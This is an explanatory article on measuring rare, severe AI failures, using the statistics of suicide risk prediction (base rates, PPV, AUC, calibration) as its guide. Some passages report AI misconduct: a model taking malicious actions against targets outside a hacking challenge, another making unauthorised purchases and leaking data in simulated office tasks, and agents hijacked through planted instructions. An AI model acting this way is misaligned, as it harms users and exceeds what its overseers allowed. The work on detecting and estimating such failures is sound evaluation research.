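# Evaluating AI systems for rare, severe failures, with suicide risk prediction as a guide

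## Why accurate-looking tests fail on rare events

Some failures of AI systems are both rare and severe. A chatbot may handle nearly every conversation about self-harm well but one in many thousands badly. Evaluators need to find out whether such failures occur and how often, preferably before release, but ordinary tests are too small for this. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers will most likely not appear in a test of 1,000, but will occur about 10,000 times in a billion.

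Psychiatry researchers have spent decades building questionnaires and statistical models to predict who will die by suicide. Many of these models rank people fairly well by the usual statistic, yet nearly all the people they flag as high-risk do not die by suicide. This is mostly because suicide is rare, so even a small error rate among the many people who will not die by suicide can produce more false alarms than correct predictions. The same problem affects any yes-or-no test for a rare event, whether the event is a death, a disease or a harmful answer from a chatbot.

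### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

A yes-or-no test has four possible outcomes. It can flag an event (a true positive, TP), flag a non-event (a false positive, FP), miss an event (a false negative, FN) or leave a non-event unflagged (a true negative, TN). Sorting cases this way requires independent evidence of the truth, such as a biopsy for a cancer test or a death record for a suicide model.

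Suppose 10 out of 100,000 people have the event, and a detector flags half of them but also wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 (TP) | about 5,000 (FP) | about 5,005 |
| Not flagged | 5 (FN) | about 94,990 (TN) | about 94,995 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

The standard measures all come from this table. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) gives the medical versions of most of them.

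- Base rate is how often the event occurs in the population before anyone applies a test: (TP + FN) / everyone. Here it is 10 / 100,000, or 0.01%.
- Sensitivity is the share of true events that the detector flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 5 / 10 = 50%.
- Specificity is the share of non-events that it leaves unflagged: TN / (TN + FP) = 95%. The remaining 5% is the false positive rate.
- Positive predictive value (PPV), which machine-learning researchers call precision, is the share of flagged cases that are true events: TP / (TP + FP) = 5 / 5,005, or about 0.1%.
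- Positive likelihood ratio (LR+) is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate: 50% / 5% = 10. A flag multiplies the odds of the event by this factor.

The detector raises about 1,000 false alarms for every true one. It is still informative, because a flagged person is ten times as likely to have the event as a person drawn at random, but the flagged person's risk is only about 1 in 1,000.

Plain accuracy, the share of all cases that a test gets right, is misleading here because it ranks a test that finds no events above one that finds half of them. A rule that predicts "never" for everyone is correct for 99,990 out of 100,000 people, which makes it 99.99% accurate, while the detector is only 95% accurate.

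### How the base rate drives the result

PPV depends on the base rate as well as on the detector:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The same calculation is easy to do by hand using odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the odds after a flag equal the prior odds times LR+. The first three base rates below come from *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025). They are yearly rates of suicide in the general population (0.01%), suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm (2%), and repeated self-harm after such treatment (16%).

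| Base rate | Prior odds | Odds after a flag (LR+ = 10) | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 10 to 9,999 | 0.1% |
| 2% | 2 to 98 | 20 to 98 | 17% |
| 16% | 16 to 84 | 160 to 84 | 66% |
| 50% | 50 to 50 | 500 to 50 | 91% |

The detector is identical in every row. The last row reflects a common test design, in which half the cases are events and half are non-events. A detector whose alarms would be wrong 999 times in 1,000 in the general population has a PPV of 91% on such a test set. Spittal and colleagues suspect that some of the high PPVs in the suicide literature are artefacts of this design. Evaluations of AI detectors have the same weakness. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audits eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving AI agents (models that act through tools such as email or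 a web browser). Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

The effect also appears in real data. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* describes a model whose top 5% of patients by predicted risk included 41% of the suicide deaths within 7 days and 45% of those within 180 days. Sensitivity barely changed, but positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who died by suicide within the period, rose from 0.2% to 1.6% because more deaths occur in six months than in a week.

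The rarer an event is, the higher a detector's positive likelihood ratio (LR+) must be for its flags to be reliable. In *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, Fanshawe and Fazel (2021) calculate that raising a 1% risk to 10%, 25% or 50% requires an LR+ of 11, 33 or 99, respectively, and they doubt that prediction tools can reach the higher values. At a base rate of 0.01%, a PPV of 50% requires an LR+ of 9,999. To achieve this in a population of 100,000, a detector with 50% sensitivity could flag only about 5 of the 99,990 people without the event.

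A weak test can have a fairly high PPV if the condition is common among the people tested. Monaghan and colleagues describe a prostate cancer test with a PPV of 26%, far higher than 0.1%, in a sample where 23% of the men had clinically significant cancer. The test's LR+ was about 1.2, so a positive result raised the probability of cancer only from 23% to 26%.

### Why a strong AUC does not help

Most detectors first compute a score and then flag every case above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more events and raises more false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC, or AUROC) summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event:

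AUC = P(score of an event > score of a non-event)

A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than guessing, and 1 means it is perfect. Each comparison takes one case from each group, so the relative size of the groups doesn't affect the value. *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* (Austin and Steyerberg, 2012) derives this independence for scores that follow normal (bell-shaped) curves.

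Their formula also gives an AUC for the worked example. If the scores of events and non-events are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and the mean for events is d standard deviations above the mean for non-events, then AUC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x. A false positive rate of 5% puts the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the mean for non-events. Half the events score above the threshold, so the mean for events is at the threshold and d = 1.645. The AUC is therefore Φ(1.16), or about 0.88.

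An AUC of 0.88 is strong for telling one event from one non-event, but the population contains 99,990 non-events. On average, about 12% of them, some 12,000 people, score higher than a randomly chosen event. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses most of the events. If the detector flags only one non-event in 1,000, the same two curves give a sensitivity of about 7%, so on average it finds fewer than one of the ten events and raises 100 false alarms.

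The two curves are idealised. For suicide in cohort studies, Spittal and colleagues report a pooled sensitivity of 45% and specificity of 95%, close to the example, but a pooled AUC of only 0.69. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested is a closer match. It looks for AI agents that an attacker has hijacked by planting instructions in the material they read, and its AUC was 0.879. At an attack rate of 2%, its PPV was 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. That is less than half the 17% in the table above, at the same base rate and practically the same AUC. The PPV is lower because Abbasi and colleagues set the threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, where the detector's LR+ works out at about 4. If attacks made up one session in 1,000, its PPV would fall to 0.4%.

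A reader cannot work out the PPV from the AUC and the base rate alone. The PPV also depends on the threshold in use, and published work often leaves out the result at that threshold. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), on predicting rare violence, notes that major validation studies of pretrial risk tools typically report AUC but rarely report PPV at the thresholds used in practice.

A detector with a low PPV can still be useful. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, object to judging suicide models by PPV alone, because the acceptable value depends on what happens to the people flagged. They cite an economic analysis of US primary care in which a safety plan and follow-up phone calls were cost-effective at a PPV of 0.07% for suicide deaths. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, needed 0.2%. The PPV of 0.1% in the worked example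 would therefore justify the safety plan and calls but not the therapy, and it would be far too low to justify detaining someone.

### Predicting, detecting and estimating

People use the word "test" for three different jobs, and evidence about one of them often says little about the others.

Suicide models use what is known beforehand to predict which cases will go wrong, but part of what decides the outcome may not have happened yet. A few AI tools attempt something similar. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predictive monitoring of language models, includes precision at a stated base rate among its metrics.

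Detection means recognising that a case has gone wrong. Monitors do this while a system is in use, and graders do it when marking test outputs. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) scores AI monitors by their miss rate (one minus sensitivity) and false alarm rate (one minus specificity). The base-rate arithmetic is the same as for prediction, but the evidence is usually much better because the transcript already contains any failure. The poor record of suicide prediction therefore doesn't imply that a grader reading a full transcript will do equally badly.

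Estimating means finding out how often a system fails, without predicting which case will be next. Most of the safety evaluations that matter here are estimates. A yearly suicide rate comes from counting deaths, which doesn't require predicting any of them. Similarly, an evaluator could establish that a chatbot fails in one conversation in 10,000 without knowing which one it will be. That figure may be enough to decide whether to release the chatbot, but it doesn't help decide which conversation to interrupt.

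Estimating does rely on detecting, since someone or something has to count the failures. If an evaluator counted every flag in the worked example as a failure, the estimated rate would be 5%, 500 times the true rate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) also separates estimating from stress-testing, in which evaluators put a model in situations that rarely arise in real use. A stress test can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

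### What carries over from suicide prediction to AI

The same base-rate arithmetic applies to AI systems. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI compares its detection of unsafe conversations to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the same base rate as in the worked example. The company estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, a detector with an LR+ of 10 would have a PPV of about 0.5%.

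Suicide prediction and AI evaluation also share the problem of having few events to learn from. Fanshawe and Fazel calculate that showing that a risk factor doubles a 1% risk takes more than 5,000 people if half the population has the factor, and more than 14,000 if a tenth does. They mention a rule of thumb that a model needs at least ten events for each factor it examines, and they cite a machine-learning study that examined 2,978 factors with 222 suicide events. An AI evaluator who runs 1,000 test conversations on a system with a 0.01% failure rate has even less to learn from, because the expected number of failures is 0.1.

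Results also depend on features of the population other than the base rate. Sensitivity and specificity can vary with the mix of cases, although textbooks usually treat them as fixed properties of a test. When Abbasi and colleagues held the attack rate at 2% and varied only the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks, the PPV ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. For a similar reason, OpenAI warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult test conversations do not represent average traffic.

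Suicide risk prediction differs from AI evaluation in that a person lives through a given month only once, while a language model can answer the identical prompt 10,000 times. If a risk model gives someone a 5% risk, no observation of that person can show whether 5% was right. Researchers can only check whether about 5% of a large group with that score died by suicide. For language models, Jones and colleagues define a prompt's elicitation probability as the share of answers that show the failure. They find many prompts where it is small but not zero, including some that the model refuses on most attempts. A single run of a prompt with an elicitation probability of 0.1% will almost always look safe, while 10,000 runs should produce about ten failures.

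A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from probabilities that it computes. Evaluators with access to those probabilities can go beyond repetition and multiply them to get the exact chance of a given answer. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to sample unusual answers on purpose and still work out how rare they are. Evaluators can also replay an old conversation with a new model, and clinicians have no comparable options with a patient.

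Repeating the same prompts accounts for the randomness in a model's answers to them, but it doesn't cover prompts missing from the test that users will send. If the failures are concentrated in a few of those, the evaluator has about as few events to study as the suicide researcher.

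## The record of suicide risk prediction

In 1983 the American psychiatrist Alex Pokorny published a five-year follow-up of 4,800 men on their first admission to a veterans' hospital in Houston. He had assessed them with a wide range of rating scales and classed 803 as high-risk. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) reports that 30 of the 803 (3.7%) died by suicide, as did 37 of the other 3,997 (0.9%).

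Critics often call such predictions mostly wrong, which can mean two things. Nearly all the flags were false alarms, since 773 of the 803 flagged men did not die by suicide. More than half of the deaths, 37 out of 67, also occurred among men rated low-risk, because there were five times as many of them, although flagged men were about four times as likely to die by suicide. Pokorny still judged most of his patients correctly, as he left 84% of the men who did not die by suicide unflagged.

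Pokorny was more concerned about false alarms than missed suicides. He wrote that a test that found only half of future suicides would be very helpful if it raised no false alarms. The tests he had would label up to a quarter of patients as future suicides to find the 1% to 5% who would die by suicide.

Three decades later, Ronald Kessler and colleagues had far better data and methods than Pokorny. They applied machine learning to detailed US Army personnel records to predict suicides among soldiers in the year after discharge from psychiatric hospitals. The table compares their result with Pokorny's. The base rates, sensitivities and positive likelihood ratios (LR+) are calculated from the counts that Nielssen and colleagues give.

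| | Pokorny | US Army study |
|---|---|---|
| Cases assessed | 4,800 men | 53,769 admissions |
| Follow-up | 5 years | 12 months |
| Flagged | 803 (17%) | 2,689 (5%) |
| Suicides among the flagged | 30 | 36 |
| Base rate | 1.4% | about 0.13% |
| Sensitivity | 45% | just over 50% |
| LR+ | 2.7 | about 11 |
| PPV | 3.7% | 1.3% |

The Army model, built thirty years later with better data and better statistics, had an LR+ four times that of Pokorny's scales. Its positive predictive value (PPV) was still only about a third of theirs, because suicide was about a tenth as common in the group and period it covered.

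Prediction performed worse in other follow-ups. Nielssen and colleagues cite a follow-up of 1,906 patients with mood disorders in which all 46 suicides occurred outside the high-risk group. In another follow-up, of people who came to English emergency departments after self-harm, 0.5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide.

### Scales, direct questions and clinical judgement

Clinicians have mostly relied on short scales that sort patients into high and low risk. In *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments*, Carter, Milner and colleagues (2017) pooled the published results for these scales and found a PPV of 5.5% for suicide and 26.3% for self-harm. The self-harm figure fell to 16.1% when they included only high-quality studies. They concluded that no high-risk label was clinically useful and that prevalence limits PPV. This limit is a practical one, since a perfect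 test would have a PPV of 100% at any base rate.

Asking people whether they are thinking about suicide does not solve this problem. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* combines 71 studies of nearly 4.7 million people, of whom 5,811 died by suicide. Of the 127,116 people with suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide), 2,082, or 1.6%, died by suicide. The other 3,729 suicides, 64% of the total, were among people with no recorded ideation. These raw totals should be interpreted cautiously because a few very large studies dominate them (the median study had 235 people), and because 42 of the 71 studies compared people who had died with selected survivors instead of following a whole group.

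It is unclear whether computers predict suicide better than clinicians. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke, Mullin and colleagues, 2021) compared 102 models, ranging from clinical judgement to machine learning. The odds ratio, which is the odds of suicide among flagged people divided by the odds among everyone else, was 4.7 for clinical judgement (uncertainty range 2.1 to 10.9) and 11.6 for machine learning (6.0 to 22.3). These ranges are wide, and the difference was not statistically significant. Leaving machine learning aside, models with more risk factors did no better than models with fewer, and newer studies did no better than older ones. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* (Shortreed, Walker and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that more elaborate modelling of the timing of events in health records did not improve prediction.

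Across all the models Corke and colleagues included, the pooled sensitivity was 44% and the pooled specificity was 84%. Pokorny's 1983 figures were within one percentage point of both. The pooled area under the curve (AUC) was 0.79, and the PPV in the 36 studies that followed whole groups was 2.8%. If anything, these figures overstate the models' accuracy, because Corke and colleagues left out studies that tested an existing scale on new patients, and where a paper offered several models of one type or several cut-offs, they used the one with the highest odds ratio.

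### What millions of records added

Electronic health records gave researchers much larger samples. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 17 cohort studies, which follow a defined group of people and count the outcomes. The studies covered 64 models, five countries and more than 14 million people, and the reviewers rated their quality as generally high. Most models had an overall classification accuracy of 0.80 or more, but for suicide deaths, most had a PPV of 1% or less.

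Belsher and colleagues then combined the models' accuracy with population suicide rates to simulate their use in health systems. PPV stayed very low under all the conditions they tried. According to HCPLive's *Suicide Prediction Models Show Significant Inaccuracy*, the seven models from the US Department of Veterans Affairs and the Department of Defense would have identified only 25% to 50% of the people who died. The review summarizes accuracy in predicting a future event as "near 0". That describes PPV fairly, but not how much a flag raises the estimated risk.

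The most recent large synthesis is by Spittal and colleagues, whose base rates appeared in the previous section. They searched the literature up to April 2025 and included 53 studies of machine-learning models, with 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. They accepted only deaths and hospital-treated self-harm as outcomes, not self-reports. Their pooled results differ by outcome and by study design. In a case-control study, researchers start with people who had the event and pick others for comparison, so they decide how common the event is in the sample.

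| Outcome and design | Estimates | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | LR+ | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 12 | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 9.9 | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 20 | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 9.4 | 17% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 13 | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 9.2 | 16% |
| Either outcome, cohort | 7 | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 6.5 | 9% |

The PPVs in the last column use base rates that Spittal and colleagues took from the cohort studies: 0.7% for suicide, 2.1% for self-harm and 1.6% for either. The PPVs of 0.1%, 17% and 66% quoted earlier come from applying an LR+ of 10 to yearly rates from outside those studies. Even the 66%, for repeated self-harm after hospital treatment, may be unachievable in practice, because clinicians most need a warning for the first days or weeks after discharge, and far fewer events happen in a few weeks than in a year.

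Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are no better than the older scales and too inaccurate to use for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. The algorithms' PPV of 6% for suicide is close to the 5.5% that Carter and colleagues report for the scales, but the comparison is only suggestive, because PPV depends on the base rate, which may differ between the two.

The 6% may also be too high. Two of the 12 suicide estimates come from Danish studies that combined a full set of cases with only a sample of the general population, so the outcome makes up about 5% of each dataset. Spittal and colleagues grouped these studies with the ordinary cohorts, which appears to have raised the base rate they used. Five of the other ten studies report a PPV of 0.3%. Even apart from the base rate, the 6% is uncertain because the LR+ for suicide could plausibly be anywhere from 3.8 to 21.9.

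The underlying research is weak. Spittal and colleagues judged three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias, 26 at high risk and 24 unclear. They excluded another 48 studies that did not report enough numbers, and they could not test for publication bias. Several studies drew on the same health systems, so the 53 are not fully independent. Follow-up mostly ranged from 30 days to two years. When a study reported several periods, the reviewers used the longest, which favours the models because PPV rises as events accumulate. Most of the known problems would push the results upwards, so they do not seem to explain the low PPVs.

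### How study design inflates results

Two of the studies that Spittal and colleagues list show how much a study's headline figure can differ from what a clinician would see. Cansel and colleagues (2023) compared emergency patients in Turkey who had attempted suicide with healthy people. Cho and colleagues (2020) used health insurance data on the general population in South Korea.

| | Cansel | Cho |
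|---|---|---|
| Design | Case-control | Cohort |
| People | 218 | 111,843 |
| Outcome | Self-harm | Suicide |
| Share with the outcome | 45% | 0.1% |
| Sensitivity | 77.6% | 65.7% |
| Specificity | 87.5% | 78.8% |
| LR+ | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| PPV | 83.5% | 0.3% |

The PPVs differ by a factor of nearly 300, while the LR+ values differ by a factor of two. Almost all of the gap in PPV comes from how many cases the researchers put in the sample. If the base rates were swapped, an LR+ of 6.2 would give a PPV of about 0.6% at a base rate of 0.1%, and an LR+ of 3.1 would give about 72% at a base rate of 45%. The studies also predict different outcomes, but that matters here mainly because self-harm is more common than suicide.

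Correcting the base rate does not remove all of the inflation. The pooled AUC for self-harm is 0.93 in case-control studies and 0.80 in cohort studies, although AUC does not depend directly on how common the event is. Corke and colleagues also found lower odds ratios in cohort studies than in controlled ones. A likely reason is the choice of comparison group, since it is easier to distinguish a patient who has just attempted suicide from a healthy volunteer than to predict which of several thousand psychiatric patients will make an attempt next month.

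The AUC of 0.93 is also less impressive than it seems. The pooled LR+ for self-harm was 9.2 in case-control studies and 9.4 in cohorts, so a flag raised the odds of self-harm by about the same factor in both. The case-control models appeared to find many more of the events (82% versus 46%), but they also falsely flagged almost twice the share of people without the event.

*Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led review of 167 models, describes further flaws. Some developers used everything in a patient's record up to the date of the suicide attempt, so their models depend on a date that no clinician knows in advance. Others compared people in hospital after an attempt with people in hospital for other reasons. Their models apply only to people who are about to have a hospital episode, who can't be identified beforehand. In data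 organised by visit, one death can count several times if the person saw a doctor more than once in the preceding 90 days.

Developers of 41 of the models had also rebalanced their data, for example by discarding most of the people without the event or by giving extra weight to those with it. In one model, each person who died by suicide counted 124 times as much as each person who did not. Rebalancing is common in machine learning when events are rare, but according to the methodological work that Seyedsalehi and colleagues cite, it does not improve the ranking of people by risk and makes the predicted risks far too high. Developers adjusted the predictions back to the true rate for only one of the 41 models.

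### Calibration and performance in real hospitals

A predicted risk is useful to a clinician only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 1 in 100 people with a predicted risk of 1% go on to have the event. Developers had checked this for 15 of the 167 models (9%). Only 14 models (8%) had an external validation, which is a test on data from new patients or another setting. Seyedsalehi and colleagues rated every development study and 27 of the 29 external validations at high risk of bias. Small samples were a common reason. The median model had fewer than two events for each candidate predictor.

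Even so, the review reaches a more hopeful conclusion than earlier ones. The median AUC in external validations was 0.81 (0.76 for models of suicide death), similar to that of prediction models elsewhere in medicine. Seyedsalehi and colleagues conclude that pessimism about suicide prediction "is not evidence-based". They single out five models that ranked patients well and were adequately calibrated on new data. One is OxMIS, which estimates the one-year risk of suicide in people with severe mental illness. The other four, by Gregory Simon and colleagues, estimate the risk of a suicide attempt or a suicide death in the 90 days after a medical visit.

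Risk estimates described as "adequate" can still include some large errors. Simon's two models of suicide death overestimated risk by a factor of two to four among patients with the top 0.5% of scores, where a health system would be most likely to intervene. OxMIS overestimated risk for the few patients whose risk it put above 5%.

Seyedsalehi and colleagues disagree with Spittal and colleagues more about the standard for judging a model than about the data. Spittal and colleagues ask whether a flag picks out people who will die by suicide or harm themselves, and it seldom does. Seyedsalehi and colleagues ask whether the model ranks people well and gives accurate probabilities, and a few models do. A model can meet the second standard and still fail the first. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 people a 1% risk of suicide each, flagging all of them would produce about 990 false alarms.

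In *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021) tested a model outside the research dataset by running it in the record system of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. At the start of each inpatient, emergency or day-surgery visit from June 2019 to April 2020, the model estimated the patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. It raised no alerts, so it could not affect patients' care. It made 115,905 predictions for 77,973 people, 85 of whom went on to attempt suicide.

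The model had reached an AUC of 0.90 in development, on a sample in which a fifth of the people had attempted suicide. In live use its AUC was 0.80 overall, but it was 0.84 in the main adult hospital, 0.70 in the emergency department and 0.54 in the psychiatric service, which is barely better than guessing. Walsh and colleagues suggest that the risk factors the model relies on are common among psychiatric patients, so they do little to distinguish those who will attempt suicide from those who won't. Attempts there were also few, and treatment may have prevented some of those that the model predicted. This last possibility complicates any study of this kind, because a correct warning is counted as a false alarm if treatment prevents the attempt.

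In the highest risk group, one in 271 visits preceded a suicide attempt. The predicted risks were far from the observed ones. In departments that already asked every patient about suicide, the model predicted a risk of 4% to 36% for the top tenth of visits, but attempts followed 7 of those 3,155 visits, or 0.2%. Walsh and colleagues used the first five months of results to recalibrate the model, rescaling its predictions to match what had happened, and calibration improved in the next five months. They could not test the model on deaths by suicide because the hospital's records did not include causes of death.

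A validation from September 2026 shows the same need for local adjustment. OxSATS, a tool developed on Swedish national registers, estimates the risk of suicide in the year after self-harm. *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model* (Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 16,130 people who had come to an English hospital after harming themselves. The tool ranked them by risk nearly as well as it had ranked Swedish patients, with a concordance index (a version of the AUC that accounts for time) of 0.73 against 0.77. But 106 people died by suicide, 57% of the number the tool predicted (which works out at about 186).

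The base rate was lower in the English data, and the two countries recorded risk factors differently. Clinicians in Oxford noted a mental health problem for 15% of patients, while 44% of the Swedish patients had a diagnosis. The English data also lacked psychiatric medication use, one of the tool's predictors. Lagerberg and colleagues adjusted the tool to the English figures, and predicted deaths then matched observed deaths. The adjustment produced this match, so it is not evidence that the tool would be accurate in another hospital.

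The move between countries reduced the accuracy of the ranking much less than the accuracy of the predicted probabilities. AUC can't be used to detect inaccurate probabilities because it depends only on the ranking, which would stay the same if every predicted risk were doubled. An evaluator who moves an AI detector from a curated test set to real traffic should expect the same problem, and will need some outcomes from that traffic to correct the probabilities.

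### The case for the models

Simon and his colleagues, who built four of the five models that the Oxford-led review endorsed, have been among the main defenders of suicide prediction. *Positive Predictive Values and Potential Success of Suicide Prediction Models* (Simon, Shortreed and Coley, 2019) responded to the criticism of low PPVs in a letter to *JAMA Psychiatry*, which had published Belsher and colleagues' review. The defenders' most concrete argument is in another letter from that summer, *Self-Reported Suicidal Ideation as a Predictor of Suicidal Behavior* (2019), about a single depression questionnaire item on thoughts of death or self-harm. Among people with a psychotic disorder, those who answered "nearly every day" had a 3.5% risk of attempting suicide in the next 90 days. The letter points out that general medicine routinely acts on prediction tools with a lower PPV.

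When models flag patients as being at high risk of suicide, a smaller share of the flags are false alarms for attempts than for deaths. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, Simon's group reported on models built from health records and depression questionnaires. Among patients of mental health specialists, 5.4% of those with scores in the top 5% attempted suicide within 90 days (about 1 in 19), and 0.26% died by suicide (about 1 in 385). The AUC was practically the same for both outcomes, 0.85 for attempts and 0.86 for deaths, so nearly all of that difference comes from attempts being more common.

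Belsher's team also advised researchers to predict more common outcomes, and Walsh and colleagues think current models are best suited to predicting suicidal thoughts and attempts. Predicting these outcomes gives a study more events and a better PPV, but the study then measures something other than death. For the same range of scores, Simon's group reported 5.4% for attempts and 0.26% for deaths, so readers would form very different impressions of the models depending on which figure they saw.

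Kessler and colleagues (2020), in *Suicide prediction models*, concede more to the critics. They accept that existing tools have little clinical value and may sometimes do more harm than good. Their objection is to the yardstick. They want researchers to tie each tool to a specific clinical decision and to judge it by net benefit instead of sensitivity or PPV. Net benefit gives credit for true positives and subtracts false positives, weighted by how much a needless intervention matters. If p is the lowest risk at which a clinician would choose to intervene, and N is the number of people assessed, then

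net benefit = (TP − FP × p / (1 − p)) / N

Suppose the men in Pokorny's study could be offered an intervention mild enough to be worthwhile at a risk of 1%. Each false positive then subtracts 1/99 of a true positive from the score, so acting on his 803 flags scores 30 − 773/99, or about 22, before dividing by N. Offering the intervention to all 4,800 men scores 67 − 4,733/99, or about 19, so using the flags is only slightly better than treating everyone. For a more burdensome intervention that requires a risk of 5%, the flags score 30 − 773/19, or about −11, and doing nothing would be better.

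In this calculation, acting on the flags is better than doing nothing exactly when the PPV is higher than p, but it also has to do better than helping everybody. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that developers had assessed clinical usefulness this way for only seven of the 167 models, and for none of those seven had they set the acceptable range of p in advance, based on the relative harms of the two kinds of error.

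Net benefit also assumes that the intervention works. Kessler and colleagues regard the effectiveness of preventive treatments as the largest gap in the evidence, because nobody can fairly estimate the value of a better prediction tool without knowing how well those treatments work. Validation studies like that of OxSATS cannot fill this gap, because they test whether predictions are accurate, not whether patients do better when clinicians act on them.

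## Defining the failure, its unit and a tolerable rate

Suicide researchers get very different results depending on whether they count attempts or deaths, and AI evaluators make a similar choice before the first trial. A figure such as "one failure in 100,000" means little until the evaluator states what counts as a failure, how severe it must be, which inputs the rate covers, and whether the 100,000 are messages, conversations or people.

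### What the definition has to contain

A formula in the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* makes most of these parts explicit:

failure rate = P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D

M is the model, x is an input and M(x) is what the model does with it. C is a detector that returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. D is the input distribution, meaning the possible inputs and how often each one occurs. The failure rate depends on C and D as well as M. D can describe ordinary use or the inputs that a red team (people who deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses) would produce, and the two rates may differ greatly.

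Even a small change to a model's instructions can change how often it fails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model, describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges and looked for malicious actions against targets outside the challenge. The model took such actions in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly.

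The rate also depends on the system around the model. In OpenAI's simulated office tasks, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and data leaks 18.8% of the time. This rate fell to 8.0% when the model had instructions on when to ask the user for approval.

The table gives a possible definition for a chatbot and the definition OpenAI used when it simulated Astra's work as a coding agent.

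| | Chatbot (illustration) | Coding agent (OpenAI's test) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Reply that encourages suicide | Action that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to |
| Severity | Could contribute to a death | Level 3 or above on a scale from 0 to 4 |
| Inputs | Conversations of users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning | 54,218 past coding tasks from inside OpenAI |
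| System | Model with all its safeguards | Model in the company's coding tool, with simulated tool responses |
| Unit | One user in one week | One final turn per task |

The definition of a failure should be precise enough for two people to reach the same verdict on the same transcript. That is difficult in mental health. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

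### One set of failures, several rates

Suppose a chatbot writes a billion messages a day and one in a million is a failure. That makes 1,000 failures a day, or 365,000 a year. Suppose also that it has 350 million users, who each receive 20 messages a week in two conversations of ten. If every failure affects a different user, the rates are as follows.

| Unit | Number in a year | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
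| Message | 365 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Conversation | 36.5 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| User-week | about 18 billion | 1 in 50,000 |
| User-year | 350 million | about 1 in 960 |

All four rates are correct, but a company that wanted to reassure people would publish the first.

The best unit is usually one long enough to contain the whole failure. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes cases in which warning signs build up over many messages, or appear in one conversation and change the meaning of a request in a later one. A grader that reads one message at a time would judge the later request harmless, so the user-week is a better unit than the message for these failures.

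### The chance of at least one failure

To convert a rate per message into a rate for something longer, start with the chance that nothing goes wrong. If each message fails with probability p, independently of the others, then n messages are all fine with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Failure rate p | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 | n = 1 million | n = 1 billion |
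|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 63% |

A one-in-a-million failure occurs once per million messages on average, but there is a 37% chance that a given million messages will contain none. The second row matches an example from Jones and colleagues, in which an attack fails thousands of times in testing and then works after about a million attempts in real use.

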